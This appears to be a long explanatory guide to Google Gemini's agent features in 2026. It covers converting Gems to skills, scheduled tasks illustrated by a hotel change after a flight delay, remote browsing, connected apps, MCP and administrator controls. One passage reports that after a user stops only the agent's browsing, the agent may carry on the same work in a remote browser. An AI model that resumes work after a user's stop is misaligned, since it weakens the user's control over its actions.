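Gems with very wide access need more care. An owner with a personal account could open a Gem to anyone with the link, or make it public so that people could find it through a Google search, and visitors did not have to sign in either way. For skills, however, Siddiqui describes sharing between an owner and named recipients. If the association put a link to its Gem on its website for residents, it should assume that the link will stop working on 17 December and remove it. It should also keep its own copies of the two PDFs, in case Google removes the Gem's Drive folder along with the Gem.

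### Work and school accounts

Organisations started later but have more time. Google planned to release skills in Workspace apps such as Docs and Slides from 5 October, and in the Gemini app for Workspace accounts from 13 October. Shortly before 13 October, it postponed the release without giving a new date, saying it wanted a "safe and reliable" launch. Mehta could not tell whether Google had found a serious fault or was making room for the new Gemini 4 Argon model, and Google's explanation would fit either.

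By 10 November, skills were arriving in Gmail, Docs, Slides, Drive, Chat and Workspace Studio, according to GadgetBond's *Google Workspace gets custom AI skills across its apps* (2026). A week later, HelenTech had them in the Gemini app on a Workspace account. Google did not move the end dates for Gems to make up for the delay, so organisations have about a month less to use both Gems and skills.

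Access to Skills in Workspace apps depends on the organisation's subscription. HelenTech lists the Starter, Standard and Plus versions of the Business and Enterprise plans, and two add-ons, Google AI Pro for Education and AI Expanded Access. Skills in the Gemini app are available more widely, and McNeal reports that Google promised them to all Workspace customers.

McNeal explains that a skill made in the Gemini app does not appear in Workspace, or vice versa, so anyone who wants a skill in both has to create it twice. Google converts Gems only into Gemini app skills. An employee who used a Gem from the side panel in Docs will therefore find its replacement in the Gemini app, but will have to create it again in Workspace to use it beside a document.

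This separation matters most for automated work. Workspace Studio lets employees build flows, which are sequences of steps that run without anyone typing a prompt. A flow might collect the week's customer complaints, have a Gem summarise them in the company's format, and email the result to a manager. Employees can no longer add the Gem step, called "Ask a Gem", to new flows, and existing flows that contain it will stop working when the organisation's Gems end.

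Automatic conversion will not repair the flow, because the converted skill is in the Gemini app and the flow is in Workspace Studio. According to Google's *Allow people to use skills in Studio and Gemini in Workspace*, a flow's "Ask Gemini" step can use skills made in Studio. So the owner has to recreate the Gem's instructions as a skill in Studio, replace the old step and test the flow, preferably well before March. A broken flow is easy to overlook, since the first sign may be a missing report.

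Administrators can turn skills in Studio and the Workspace apps on or off for everyone or for some users. The setting is under Workspace Studio in the Admin console, Google's control panel for organisations, and changing it requires a particular administrator privilege. If an administrator turns skills off, users lose access to their existing skills and to the page for making new ones. Studio's logs record when people create, edit, share and run skills, which should help administrators see who relies on them before changing the setting.

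Gem sharing has a different control. Google turned sharing on by default in 2025 and let administrators disable it for the whole organisation, a unit or a group. Sharing also follows the organisation's Drive rules, so employees who can share Drive files with outsiders can share Gems with them too. The menu on Google's administrator help page *About the transition from Gems to skills* lists a page for turning Gem sharing on or off but none for sharing skills in the Gemini app, though that control may be elsewhere. Until administrators find it or try sharing a skill from a test account, they would be unwise to assume that a ban on sharing Gems also covers skills.

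Google will convert any remaining Gems itself, so an administrator who does nothing should not lose employees' instructions. The administrator's work is mainly to find the flows that use Gems, decide who may use and share skills, and warn the owners of widely shared Gems to test their replacements. The University of Michigan still recommends that people recreate custom Gems as skills before June. Both versions then exist for a while, so the owner can give them the same prompt and compare the answers.

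Some teachers offer Gems to pupils through Google Classroom, or through another learning platform connected to Gemini by a standard called LTI. From 1 June 2027, Google will remove Gems from these platforms and put the draft skills in the Gemini app. Teachers will still have their Gems' instructions, but pupils will no longer find the Gems next to their assignments. Guided Learning, the tutoring mode, does not yet work in skills.

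Age limits make Gems even harder to replace in schools. Users a school has marked as under 18 cannot create or share skills in Workspace Studio, and Google first released skills in the Gemini app only to adults. Unless Google changes this, a teacher could use a converted skill to prepare a quiz but could not share the skill with students under 18, as they might have done with the Gem. The June date falls near the end of the school year in much of the northern hemisphere, so most teachers there can finish the year with their existing Gems and plan the next one without them.

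## How a task runs from request to result

In Google's terms, a task is what the user wants done, a schedule is when to do it, and a skill is how. The agent plans the work, carries it out using the user's apps, a browser or code, and pauses when it needs an answer or approval. Because most of this happens on Google's computers, much of a task can continue after the user switches off their devices.

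### Tasks and schedules

Google defines a task as a high-level goal and gives the example "Plan and manage my business trip to London". The user doesn't have to list the smaller jobs in it, such as finding a hotel near the meetings. A task can also be a single question that takes some research. Steele (2026), in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free, including calls to businesses*, mentions that the head of the Gemini app had the agent work out why an electricity bill was unusually high. Each task has a thread, which looks like a chat and holds the user's instructions and the agent's replies.

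A schedule starts a task without a new prompt. Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* describes three types:

| Type | What starts the task | Google's example |
|---|---|---|
| Time-based | A set time, once or at intervals from hourly to yearly | List the day's priorities every day at 7 a.m. |
| Gmail monitor | An email that matches a Gmail filter | Draft a reply when the user's manager sends an action item |
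| Topic monitor | An event in news, finance, sport, local life or another subject | Email the details of each new food pop-up in the user's city |

Users can ask for any of these in a task thread. They can also set up time-based schedules using a form with fields for a name, a time and the instructions. A "Run now" command lets them test a schedule immediately.

Time-based schedules stay in the time zone where the user created them. Someone who sets up a 7 a.m. briefing in Boston and then travels to Denver will get it at 5 a.m. local time unless they ask Gemini to change it.

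The instructions for a schedule can also name a skill. This is safer than letting Gemini choose one, since there may be nobody watching when the scheduled task starts.

### A flight delay

One of Google's examples of a schedule is "When my flight is delayed, notify me and propose an update to my itinerary". Suppose a traveller in Boston is flying to Atlanta on Thursday evening and has booked a hotel there for Thursday and Friday nights. The room costs $180 a night, and the hotel accepts changes until 6 p.m. on the day of arrival. The traveller sets up a schedule with the instruction "When the airline emails me about a delay to my Atlanta flight, check whether my hotel booking still works and propose a change."

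This is a Gmail monitor, so its filter determines which emails start a task. A filter that matches every email from the airline will also start tasks for seat offers, while one that matches only the word "delayed" will miss an email headed "Schedule change". The broader filter is better here, because an unnecessary task only uses up some of the traveller's allowance, while a missed delay could mean they lose the room.

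At 2 p.m. on Thursday the airline emails to say that the flight will now leave at 8 a.m. on Friday. The task should start soon afterwards, but Google describes start times as approximate and warns of delays when the app is busy. It also advises against using monitors for urgent jobs, such as buying tickets the moment they go on sale. Four hours should be enough here, but if the email had arrived at 5.50 p.m., the traveller would have done better to phone the hotel.

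The traveller could also start a task without scheduling it, by switching the app from Chat to Task and typing "My Atlanta flight now leaves on Friday morning. Change my hotel booking." They can attach files from their device, Google Drive or Gemini Notebook, which would help if the hotel's confirmation was not in Gmail.

### The plan, and the choice of skills and apps

Google designed the agent to show what it plans to do after it receives a request. For the hotel, the plan might look like this:

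1. Find the new departure time in the airline's email.
2. Find the hotel booking in Gmail and the first Atlanta appointment in Google Calendar.
3. Check the hotel's rules on changes.
4. Propose a new booking and ask for approval.
5. Change the booking on the hotel's website.
6. Update the calendar and draft an email to the traveller's host.

For the first two steps, the agent needs access to Gmail and Calendar, which the user grants by connecting Google Workspace to the Gemini app. It can also use earlier chats, the user's location, and Personal Intelligence, a feature that tailors Gemini's answers using information from the user's Google apps. The agent has been able to read several sources at the same time since 13 July, according to Google's *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026), so it can look through the emails and the calendar together.

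A travel-booking skill could give the agent the traveller's preferences, such as keeping the same hotel if possible, choosing only refundable rates, and paying no more than $200 a night. Without them, the agent might propose a cheaper hotel on the other side of the city.

### The user's own Chrome and the remote browser

The agent can read about the booking in Gmail, but it must use the hotel's website to change the booking. It can open the site in the user's Chrome browser, which Google calls the local browser, or in a remote browser on Google's computers.

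Google connected the agent to users' own Chrome browsers on 30 July, at first only in the United States. Coimbra and Dsilva (2026) wrote in *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome* that the agent could, with permission, use a person's logged-in accounts and saved passwords. Their examples were arranging apartment viewings and starting a flight booking. The feature, called auto browse, works only with Chrome on a computer. Chrome asks for permission the first time the agent tries to connect on that device, and the agent asks for confirmation before each task that involves browsing.

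The traveller may already be signed in to the hotel's site in the local browser, but the computer has to stay awake with Chrome running. If the traveller closes the laptop at 3 p.m., the agent may move the work to the remote browser.

The remote browser can keep working while the laptop is closed, but it does not share the sign-ins in the traveller's own Chrome. If the hotel's site asks for a password, the task stops until the traveller takes over. To do this on the Gemini website, the traveller opens the panel beside the task thread, clicks "Remote browser" and then "Take over task", and signs in on the page. Clicking "Go back to Gemini" returns control to the agent.

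Google saves cookies from the remote browser, including those that keep a person signed in to a website, so the agent may not need a new sign-in the next time it uses the same hotel's site. Users can delete this data in the settings, and Google may also delete it automatically.

Saved passwords may prevent some of these interruptions. Europa Press' *El agente Gemini Spark de Google ahora se llama 'Tasks'* (2026) lists sign-in with Google Password Manager among the features available in the United States in November, but doesn't say whether this sign-in works in the remote browser.

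Steele notes that United Airlines has announced a policy restricting AI agents' access to its platform. If the traveller's airline or hotel does the same, the agent can still read the emails and suggest a change, but the traveller will have to make it.

### Code and local files

The agent can also run programs on a remote computer. The hotel change probably doesn't need any, but the expenses after the trip might. Suppose the traveller uploads 30 receipts as PDFs and asks for a total by category. The agent could write a short program to extract the amounts, add them up and list any receipts without a date, then put the results in Google Sheets. A program adds more reliably than a model working in text, but the total will still be wrong if the program reads $18.00 as $180.0, so the traveller should compare a few amounts with the receipts.

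Google keeps the files and data from this work on the remote computer for later sessions. The settings have one button to delete them and another to delete the remote browser's data.

Since June, the agent has been able to work with files on a user's Mac. Google's examples include organising folders and building documents from local files. Users have been able to start this work from another device since July, so the traveller could use a phone in Atlanta to ask for a presentation stored on a Mac in Boston, provided the Mac is on.

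### Following, changing and stopping a task

The panel beside the thread, which Google calls the work panel, shows the completed, current and planned steps. It also lists the files the agent has read or changed, the skills and apps it has used, and the task's schedules. If the traveller sees a hotel confirmation from last year's trip among the files, they can correct the agent before it changes the wrong booking.

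The traveller can add instructions in the thread while the agent is working. If the host moves a meeting to Saturday afternoon, the traveller can write "Keep the room until Sunday" without restarting the task. Google, quoted by Europa Press, says the agent also asks questions when an instruction is ambiguous. For example, "Change my hotel booking" could mean dropping Thursday night or moving both nights back by a day.

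Before submitting the change on the hotel's website, the agent should stop and ask for confirmation. The traveller gets a phone notification, which since July has included more detail about what the agent needs. Google doesn't send the notification if the traveller already has the task open on the Gemini website.

The hotel's deadline still applies while the task waits. If the traveller doesn't see the notification until 7 p.m., the agent may miss the 6 p.m. limit even though it has finished all the preparation. Google doesn't say how long a task will wait or whether it sends a reminder. Writing "Go ahead if the fee is under $30" in the original request may not help, because Google designed the agent to ask before certain actions.

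Clicking "Stop" in Chrome's side panel ends the agent's browsing but not the task. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* says that closing the tab has the same effect. The agent then looks for another way to continue, and may open the remote browser, use a different tool or give up. To cancel the whole task, the user has to click "Stop" in the task's own text box. A traveller who stops only the browsing because the agent has picked the wrong date could find it filling in the same form in the remote browser.

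### The result

Suppose the traveller approves the change at 3.30 p.m. and the hotel charges a $25 fee. The traveller now pays $205 for Friday night and the fee, instead of $360 for two nights. The agent notifies the traveller that it has finished. The thread should contain the new booking details, and the draft to the host should be in Gmail.

The traveller should still look for a confirmation from the hotel, since the agent could have misread an error message as a success. When the agent changes an item in Google Workspace, it provides a link to that item, so the traveller can open the calendar entry and restore it. The hotel booking has no such link, and any further change depends on the hotel's rules.

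Rijo (2026), in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*, reports that Google acknowledges the agent still makes mistakes and sometimes leaves the final click to the user. For the hotel, the agent would complete the form but leave the traveller to press "Confirm". That is useful if the traveller notices in time, but the old booking remains in place until they press the button.

After the trip, the traveller can ask follow-up questions in the same thread. Deleting the thread also deletes its schedules, so anyone clearing out old threads should first check them for schedules they still use.

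### What continues when the user's device is off

| Part of the work | If the user's computer is off |
|---|---|
| Reading Gmail, Calendar and Drive | Continues |
| Running code on the remote computer | Continues |
| Browsing in the remote browser | Continues until a site needs the user, for example to sign in |
| Browsing in the user's own Chrome | Stops there, but may move to the remote browser |
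| Using files stored only on a Mac | Cannot continue until the Mac is on |
| Steps that need confirmation | Wait for the user, who may be able to answer from a phone |

Google's help pages conflict on whether schedules run when the user's device is off. According to the page about schedules, the agent runs in the cloud and "keeps working even if your device is turned off". But the August version of the main help page lists the effects of turning Spark off, and one of them is that schedules will not run while Spark is off "or if your device is off".

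The first version is more likely to be right for most schedules. It matches Google's description of the agent since May, and a 7 a.m. summary of emails needs nothing from the user's computer. The second may refer to schedules that use the computer's browser or files. Someone who depends on a schedule can check by scheduling a harmless task, such as a weather summary, to run while their laptop and phone are off.

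### The virtual machine

In November, Google said that Gemini carries out tasks in an isolated virtual machine dedicated to the user's account, according to Europa Press. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software. One physical computer can run many of them, each with its own operating system and files.

The machines run on a Google Cloud service called Agent Compute Engine, which Google presented on 22 October. Google engineers Venkatapathy and Jnagal (2026) explain in *Agent Compute Engine deep dive* that the company built the service because conventional cloud computing was not designed for hundreds of millions of agents.

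Le Fil IA's *Google Cloud lance Agent Compute Engine* (2026) briefly describes how Google divides each agent into two parts. The "brain", the software that sends requests to the AI model, stays outside the virtual machine. The "hands" are inside it, where the agent runs code, commands and browsers. AI agents wrote this summary and nobody read it before publication, so the finer details may be unreliable.

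In the hotel example, the model would choose "open the booking page" as the next step, and the browser inside the virtual machine would open it. The software outside the virtual machine would then pass the page's contents back to the model, which would choose what to do next. If the agent ran a faulty program while adding up the receipts, the damage should stay inside the virtual machine. This isolation would not stop the agent from sending a bad email, because the agent has permission to use the traveller's Gmail account.

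EconoTimes' *Google Cloud Plans Preview of Isolated Agent Compute Engine* (2026) reports that the service can also suspend an idle virtual machine and restore it later. This would suit a task that works for three minutes and then waits two hours for an answer, though Google has not said that it handles paused tasks this way.

It is unclear whether all of a user's tasks share one machine. Le Fil IA describes a separate machine for each session of an agent, while Europa Press describes one dedicated to the account. Both could be true if each session gets a machine that only that account can use. Google's August help page mentioned a remote computer without naming the system behind it, so users may have had a similar arrangement before November.

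### The models behind the agent

Google has named the model behind the agent twice, in May and in November. The other two models in this table reached the Gemini app in between:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Connection with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Powered Spark at its launch |
| 21 July | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Released to all app users; use in Spark not stated |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | Released to Pro and Ultra subscribers; use in Tasks not stated |
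| 17 November | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Powers the free version of Tasks |

Google may well have moved Spark to 3.6 Flash in July, since it called the model an upgraded version of Flash and recommended it for projects with several steps. The evidence on whether the agent now uses Argon is ambiguous. In the release note that Releasebot reproduces, Google says it built Argon to take users' "most complex tasks from start to finish". That sounds like the agent's work, but the note's examples are analysing a financial report, creating a presentation and building a 3D model, which people can also ask for in a chat. *Gemini app rolling out Gemini 4 Argon* (Li, 2026) reported the model's release in the app a day after Li found the new Task button, but the timing alone does not show that the agent uses it. Subscribers' tasks may run on Argon, Hydrogen or a mixture of the two.

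The model is only part of the system. Gizmochina's *7 things you can do with Gemini Spark* (2026) reported in May that Spark combined Gemini 3.5 with Antigravity, Google's system for running agents, which programmers also use for coding. A better model might interpret "change my hotel booking" more accurately, but it would still need a password to sign in to the hotel's site.

### Usage limits

Google measures use of the Gemini app by how much computing it requires. For the agent, this depends on how many requests a person makes each day and how complex they are. Changing one hotel booking should use less of the allowance than comparing 20 hotels. Google doesn't translate the allowance into a number of tasks, so users can't easily work out in advance how many they can run. The app warns them when they are close to the limit, and more expensive subscriptions have higher limits.

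A scheduled task will not run if the user has reached the limit when it is due to start, which makes frequent schedules risky. A task that checks for hotel emails every hour runs 168 times a week, even if none arrive. A Gmail monitor would start a task only when a matching email arrives, which might be once or twice a week.

In July and August, Google also allowed no more than 15 tasks to run at the same time. A user at the limit had to wait for a task to finish before starting another, and a schedule due at that moment would not run. Someone with 16 schedules set for 9 a.m. on Monday could avoid this by spreading them over the morning. Google doesn't say whether a task that is waiting for the user's approval counts towards the 15.

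A separate limit allowed 50 active schedules. To add another, the user had to pause or delete one first.

Computing-based limits very probably still apply. They cover the whole Gemini app and vary by subscription, so people with free accounts can expect the smallest allowance. It is less certain that the 15-task cap still applies. It dates from when only subscribers could use the agent, and Google didn't mention it when announcing free access in the November release note. Google may have kept the cap or set a lower one for free accounts. Few people are likely to need 15 tasks at once, so the computing limit will usually matter more.

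### What the new name changed

Before October, Spark was a separate part of the app. On the website, "Switch to Spark" led to Spark's own pages for tasks, schedules and skills. Android Authority's *Google could soon put Spark front and center in the Gemini app* (2026) mentions an earlier attempt to make Spark easier to reach, an "Assign Task" option that the publication had found in August.

*Assigning tasks to Gemini just got a little easier* (Kerns, 2026) describes two changes that came with the "Chat" and "Task" buttons in October. A "Scheduled" page, which lists current and past tasks, replaced Spark in the menu. A history called "All" replaced "Recents" and contains both chats and tasks, with a filter to separate them. On 14 October, Android Authority confirmed that the redesign had reached Android phones and iPhones, but had not yet seen it on the website.

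The combined history helps people who can't remember whether they planned a trip in a chat or a task. The buttons make the agent easier to find, but they also make it easier to type a request in the wrong mode. If the traveller asks for a hotel change while "Chat" is selected, Gemini may only explain how to contact the hotel.

The agent stayed the same, and Kerns found Spark tasks on the new Scheduled page. The move to Gemini 4 Hydrogen came five weeks later, so that model didn't cause any change in results people noticed in mid-October.

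### Google Tasks and scheduled actions

The new name is easy to confuse with two older features:

| Feature | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in Gemini | Carries out a job in several steps | Change the hotel booking after a flight delay |
| Google Tasks | Keeps a list of to-dos and reminders | "Call the hotel on Thursday" |
| Scheduled actions in chat | Run a prompt at set times and return the answer in a chat | Suggest five blog post ideas every Sunday |

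Google's *Capture your tasks & reminders with Gemini Apps* explains that users who have connected Google Workspace can ask Gemini to add or show items in Google Tasks. Adding "Call the hotel on Thursday" creates a reminder, but the user still has to make the call.

Since 29 June the agent has also been able to find, add, update and delete items in Google Tasks, so "Clear my old tasks" could refer to items on the to-do list or to threads in the Gemini app. Google warns that the agent can change many private items on the list at once without asking for confirmation, so it helps to name the app, as in "In Google Tasks, delete the items I have completed."

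Scheduled actions are closer to the agent's schedules. One example in Tom's Guide's *Gemini just caught up to ChatGPT in one key way* is a summary of the user's calendar and email every weekday at 8 a.m. A user can also turn an ordinary prompt into a scheduled action by adding a sentence such as "repeat this every Tuesday at 10am", as an Android Authority writer did for a weekly report on technology news. The phone app sends a notification when the answer is ready. Otherwise, the answer appears at the top of the list of chats with a blue dot beside it.

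Either feature could produce that morning summary. The agent's schedules work better when the job should start after an event, or when the user wants something done with the result. A scheduled action could summarise the traveller's calendar at 8 a.m. on Thursday, but it would not react to the airline's email at 2 p.m. or change the booking on the hotel's website.

Google's help pages treat the agent's scheduled work and scheduled actions separately, and users may need to change them in different places. Kerns describes the new Scheduled page as a list of the agent's work, while Tom's Guide found scheduled actions on their own page in the settings. Someone who keeps getting an unwanted summary may need to check both pages.

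## How connected skills and apps are managed

Users can add skills and connected apps, and turn them off, in Google's Customise menu. Skills give Gemini instructions for doing a job, while connected apps give it information to work on or a service to act in. In organisations, administrators decide which apps Gemini can access, but they have much less control over skills.

### The Customise menu

Customise (spelled "Customize" in American English) is in the app's left-hand menu, though on the website users may have to click "More" to see it. Before October, connected apps were in the settings. Google's release note describes the new menu as a place to "tailor how Gemini responds and connects to your everyday tools". It has three tabs, according to Digital Matters' *Gemini Connected Apps and the New Customize Menu* (2026), which draws on Google's help page:

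| Tab | What it lists | What users can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Discover | Suggested apps and skills | Add them |
| Connectors | Connected apps, and others the user could connect | Connect an app, read about it or disconnect it |
| Skills | The user's skills, and ready-made ones | Add, edit or turn off a skill |

Clicking an app under Connectors opens a description with example prompts and a list of what the app can and can't do. To remove the connection, the user opens "More options" and chooses "Disconnect". When a user turns off a skill, Google probably keeps its instructions for later, because it kept them for people whose Spark subscription ended.

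The menu is available to signed-in users aged 18 or over on the web, Android phones, iPhones, Windows and macOS. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini is getting a new place to manage apps and skills*, dated the start of the release to 21 October, when Google announced the menu on its Workspace blog. But HelenTech's *Gemini アプリに「カスタマイズ」メニューが追加。「スキル」と「コネクタ」を 1 か所で管理* (2026) gives 13 October, and reports that the menu had been in use on a personal and a Workspace account for more than a week by the time of the announcement. Google allowed up to 15 days for the release, so counting from 13 October, the menu should have reached everyone by about 28 October.

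Google has left some of the menu unexplained. According to the release note, users can control how Gemini responds, but the help page describes no setting for this, and Digital Matters could not find out what it looks like. The help page also doesn't seem to cover deleting a skill. Google's instructions for connected apps and for the agent don't explain whether disconnecting an app stops a task that is already using it, so it is safer to stop the task first.

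The number of connected apps is uncertain. Google's release note gives "more than 40", while its table of connected apps had 83 entries on 19 October, including phone makers' apps such as Samsung Notes. Sood (2026), in *Google is making Gemini and Search work better*, reported more than 50 at the end of the month, but that figure covers Google Search as well as Gemini.

### What connecting an app does

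Connecting an app gives Gemini permission to use the user's account with that service. Depending on the app, Gemini can then read data, take actions or do both. Users can connect an app in the menu or type @ in a chat and pick one. If the app isn't connected yet, Gemini either connects it or asks for permission first. Google says some apps work with Gemini automatically, so even users who have never connected one may want to check the list.

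Most connected apps need the "Keep Activity" setting to be on. In June, turning it off disabled all connected apps on the website and on iPhones. On Android, only four still worked: Phone, Messages, WhatsApp and Utilities, which controls the device.

Gemini can always use public results from Google Search, even if the user has connected no apps. If Keep Activity is on, it can also use public information from Flights, Hotels, Maps and YouTube. The user can then ask for flights to Lisbon, for example, but Gemini would need access to their Gmail to find a ticket they have already bought.

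Gmail and Drive show how much a single connection can cover. In August, both belonged to one connected app called Google Workspace, along with Docs, Calendar, Keep and Google Tasks. The user also had to leave on a Gmail setting that shares data with other Google products. With that connection in place, the agent could do the following, according to Google:

| Action | In Gmail | In Drive |
|---|---|---|
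| Reading | Search and summarise emails | Search for files, and read them and their comments |
| Drafting | Write new emails and replies | Create documents, spreadsheets and presentations |
| Editing | Add labels and archive newsletters | Rename files and change their contents |
| Deleting | Not on Google's list | Delete files |

Google designed the agent to ask for confirmation before it sends messages or modifies data. It also requires the user to review planned edits to shared documents, where a mistake would affect other people. Suppose a tenant tells the agent to find the deposit in the newer of two versions of a lease in Drive, email the figure to the landlord and delete the older version. Finding the figure changes nothing in the tenant's account, and a draft email is easy to discard. Sending the email and deleting the old lease are harder to reverse, and the agent is designed to ask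 before doing either.

Ordinary chats could do less with the same connection. In August they could find and summarise emails and documents and add events to the calendar, but Google warned that they couldn't create or delete documents, move files between folders, or look at pictures in Drive. Google has since relaxed some of these limits. 石井 (2026), in *新機能11個！2026年10月版「Gemini Drops」*, lists creating and editing files among the app's new features for October.

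In a new chat, the user also had to mention the service or the type of content, as in "Summarise my recent emails from the school". They didn't have to mention it again in a follow-up such as "When is sports day?"

Google's instructions describe a single switch for each app, with no read-only option. The tenant therefore can't use the switch to let the agent read Drive but not delete from it, and has to rely on the confirmations instead. Google limits some connections itself. In November it began letting people connect Google Wallet to AI Mode, the chatbot in Google Search, and said AI Mode could read information from their accounts but not move money.

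Users can withdraw Gemini's access to a connected app at any time, but disconnecting the app doesn't undo anything Gemini has already done. For example, if a tenant disconnects Workspace after Gemini has emailed their landlord about a lease, the landlord still has the email, and a summary of the lease may remain in the chat.

### Third-party apps and the Model Context Protocol

One way for a third-party app to describe its functions to Gemini is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024 for connecting AI systems to tools and data. A company that supports MCP runs an MCP server, a program that offers a list of tools to any compatible AI system. Without a common standard, the company would have to build a separate connection for each AI assistant.

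For example, a user of Asana, a service for planning projects, might ask which of their jobs are overdue:

1. The AI system reads the server's list of tools. Each has a name, a description and a list of the details it needs.
2. The model chooses a tool for searching jobs and fills in the user's name and today's date.
3. The server checks that the user has given permission and runs the search.
4. The server returns the overdue jobs, and the model uses them to write its answer.

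The model can do only what the listed tools allow through the connection. If Asana's server had a search tool but no delete tool, the model could not use it to delete an Asana task, however the user phrased the request.

Google has used MCP in the agent since June, when it announced support for custom connections in *Gemini Spark updates*. These let users add a service that Google doesn't offer itself, if that service has an MCP server. According to Digital Matters, custom connections work only with personal accounts. In the same announcement, Google introduced ready-made connections to Canva, Dropbox and others, but did not say whether they also use MCP.

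On 28 October, Google launched the Connected Apps Platform, another route for developers, which lets companies bring their apps into Gemini and Search (Li, 2026, *Google adding more Connected Apps to Gemini & Search*). The platform is still in preview and developers have to sign up, according to Diaz (2026), in *'Connected Apps Platform' preview for devs, but users are getting more, too*.

A service without a connected app may still be within the agent's reach through a browser, like the hotel's website in the flight example.

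### The partners by late 2026

Google began with OpenTable, Canva and Instacart in May and added most of the others from August onwards. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini gains 14 third-party apps including Experian and Adobe*, counted 27 named partners in 42 days. By late November, the third-party apps for Gemini included these:

| Use | Apps |
|---|---|
| Food and shopping | Albertsons, Instacart, OpenTable, Safeway, Shaw's, Shopify, Target |
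| Design and websites | Adobe, Canva, Squarespace, Webflow |
| Files, data and code | Airtable, Dropbox, GitHub |
| Finding a home | apartments.com, Zillow Rentals |
| Music, events and exercise | iHeartRadio, Peloton, SeatGeek, Spotify, Ticketmaster |
| Health and personal finance | Experian, Zocdoc |

The list draws on Google's announcements and on reports including *Gemini just got a big upgrade with new connected apps* (McNeal, 2026). The four supermarket and department store chains (Albertsons, Safeway, Shaw's and Target) were the latest additions, on 20 November. Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces that announcement, which also covers the tax firm H&R Block and two services for finding tradespeople, Angi and Thumbtack, but for Search rather than the Gemini app.

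Few people can use every app on the list. When Google added 14 partners in September, Rijo criticised the company for not saying which countries, accounts or subscriptions they would work with. The October release note was clearer, listing only some apps as available outside the United States, in other English-speaking regions, Brazil and India. At the end of October, 石井 found that skills were available in Japanese but the additional app connections were not. Many users outside the United States can therefore use Customise mainly for skills and Google's own apps.

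The available apps also depend on the device, since an app that works only on Android phones does not appear on an iPhone or the website.

### A meeting skill without a calendar

Suppose a purchasing manager has a meeting with a supplier at 10 a.m. and asks Gemini to use prep-for-meetings, Google's ready-made skill for writing briefs. Google hasn't published a full list of the skill's steps, but a skill of this kind might work as follows:

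| Step | What it needs | Result without Calendar |
|---|---|---|
| Find the meeting and the guests | Calendar | Fails |
| Find recent emails from the guests | Gmail and the guests' names | Fails unless the manager gives the names |
| Find the contract | Drive and the supplier's name | Fails unless the manager gives the name |
| Write a one-page brief | The skill's instructions | Works with whatever information Gemini has |

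The skill is still switched on, with the same instructions to list the guests, the open questions and the last agreed price in a brief. But Gemini can't look up who is coming without permission to open the calendar, and editing the skill can't grant that permission.

On a personal account, if Google Workspace is still a single connection, turning it off disconnects Gmail and Drive as well as the calendar. The second and third steps then fail even if the manager supplies the names. In a chat, Gemini should offer to reconnect Workspace, but if the brief is a task scheduled for 7 a.m., there may be no one there to accept.

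On a work account, an administrator can disable Calendar alone. Gmail and Drive may still work, but Google warns that if a user requests several actions in one prompt and any required service is off, Gemini completes none of them. In Google's example, a user asks for a calendar event and a reminder while Google Tasks is disabled, and gets neither. Google doesn't say whether this rule applies to the steps in a skill. If the brief fails completely, the manager could type in the time and guests and ask separately for the emails and the contract.

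Google cautions that Gemini can invent details or use an old email when there is a newer one. A brief that looks complete but contains such a mistake may be worse than an error message, so the manager should check the sources listed below the answer, particularly for the price.

When Calendar is connected and the skill is turned off, Gemini can find the meeting, the emails and the contract, but it has to choose what to include in the brief. It may write three pages when the manager wanted one.

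### What administrators can allow or block

Workspace administrators manage these connections in the Admin console, but not all in the same place:

| What Gemini or another agent can use | Where the control is | What the administrator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail, Drive, Docs, Calendar, Keep and Google Tasks in the Gemini app | Generative AI > Gemini app | Allow or block access |
| Maps, YouTube, Flights and Hotels in the Gemini app | Generative AI > Gemini app | Allow or block access |
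| Business services in Workspace apps | Apps > Google Workspace > Gemini for Workspace > Third-Party Connectors | Choose which services to allow |
| Workspace data, for other companies' agents | Security > API Controls | Manage access, require confirmations and see logs |

The first two controls can apply to the whole organisation, a department or a chosen group, and the group setting overrides the others. A law firm could block Gmail and Drive for its litigation department but allow them for a few litigators in a test group. If the firm later blocks access for everyone, existing chats remain, but Gemini cannot fetch anything more from Workspace.

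Administrators don't need to block most of the partner apps in the Customise menu on work accounts, because Digital Matters found that Google's table lists nearly all third-party apps, including Canva and Airtable, as available only to personal accounts.

On 15 September, Google (2026) used MCP to connect Gemini in Workspace to business services, namely Asana, Atlassian Rovo, HubSpot, Mailchimp, QuickBooks, Monday and Salesforce. Employees can use these services from the Gemini side panel in Docs, Sheets and Slides, or in Google Chat. The connections are on by default, so an administrator who wants to approve each service before employees use it has to turn them off.

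Skills are harder to control than apps. In October, Google told administrators that they could control skills in Workspace Studio but not in the Gemini app. Blocking Gmail and Drive stops a skill from reading company data there, but employees can still run it on text that they paste in. Google released skill sharing in November and may also have added controls since its October statement.

Other companies' agents can also use MCP to access Workspace data. Google made its MCP servers for Workspace generally available on 24 November. Administrators can require users to confirm sensitive actions in these agents, such as sharing data, while routine actions, such as creating a draft, go ahead without confirmation. From 1 February 2027, Google will require outside agents to use MCP to access Workspace data and to identify themselves as agents when they connect.

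## Phone calls, purchases and free access since November 2026

On 17 November 2026 Google made Tasks free for adults in the United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India. It also let the agent phone businesses, pay by card, and take requests by text message and email, starting in the United States.

### From a $99.99 subscription to free access

The agent went from a subscription costing $99.99 a month to free in less than six months:

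| Date in 2026 | Who got access | US price per month |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Ultra subscribers in the United States | $99.99 |
| 17 June | Ultra subscribers in some other countries | |
| 14 July | Ultra subscribers in most countries where the Gemini app operates | |
| 16 July | Pro subscribers in the United States | $19.99 |
| From 29 July | Pro subscribers in Australia, over several weeks | |
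| 17 November | Adults in six countries | Free |

9to5Google's *Gemini Spark rolls out to Google AI Ultra in the US* reports the May release, and Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026) reports the Australian one. Google lists the June and July releases in its log of changes to Spark. In July, APH Networks' *Google's Gemini Spark Agentic AI Assistant Now Rolling Out to More Users* quoted the prices from PCMag. It was then unclear whether Google would ever offer Spark to free users or subscribers to its $7.99 Plus plan.

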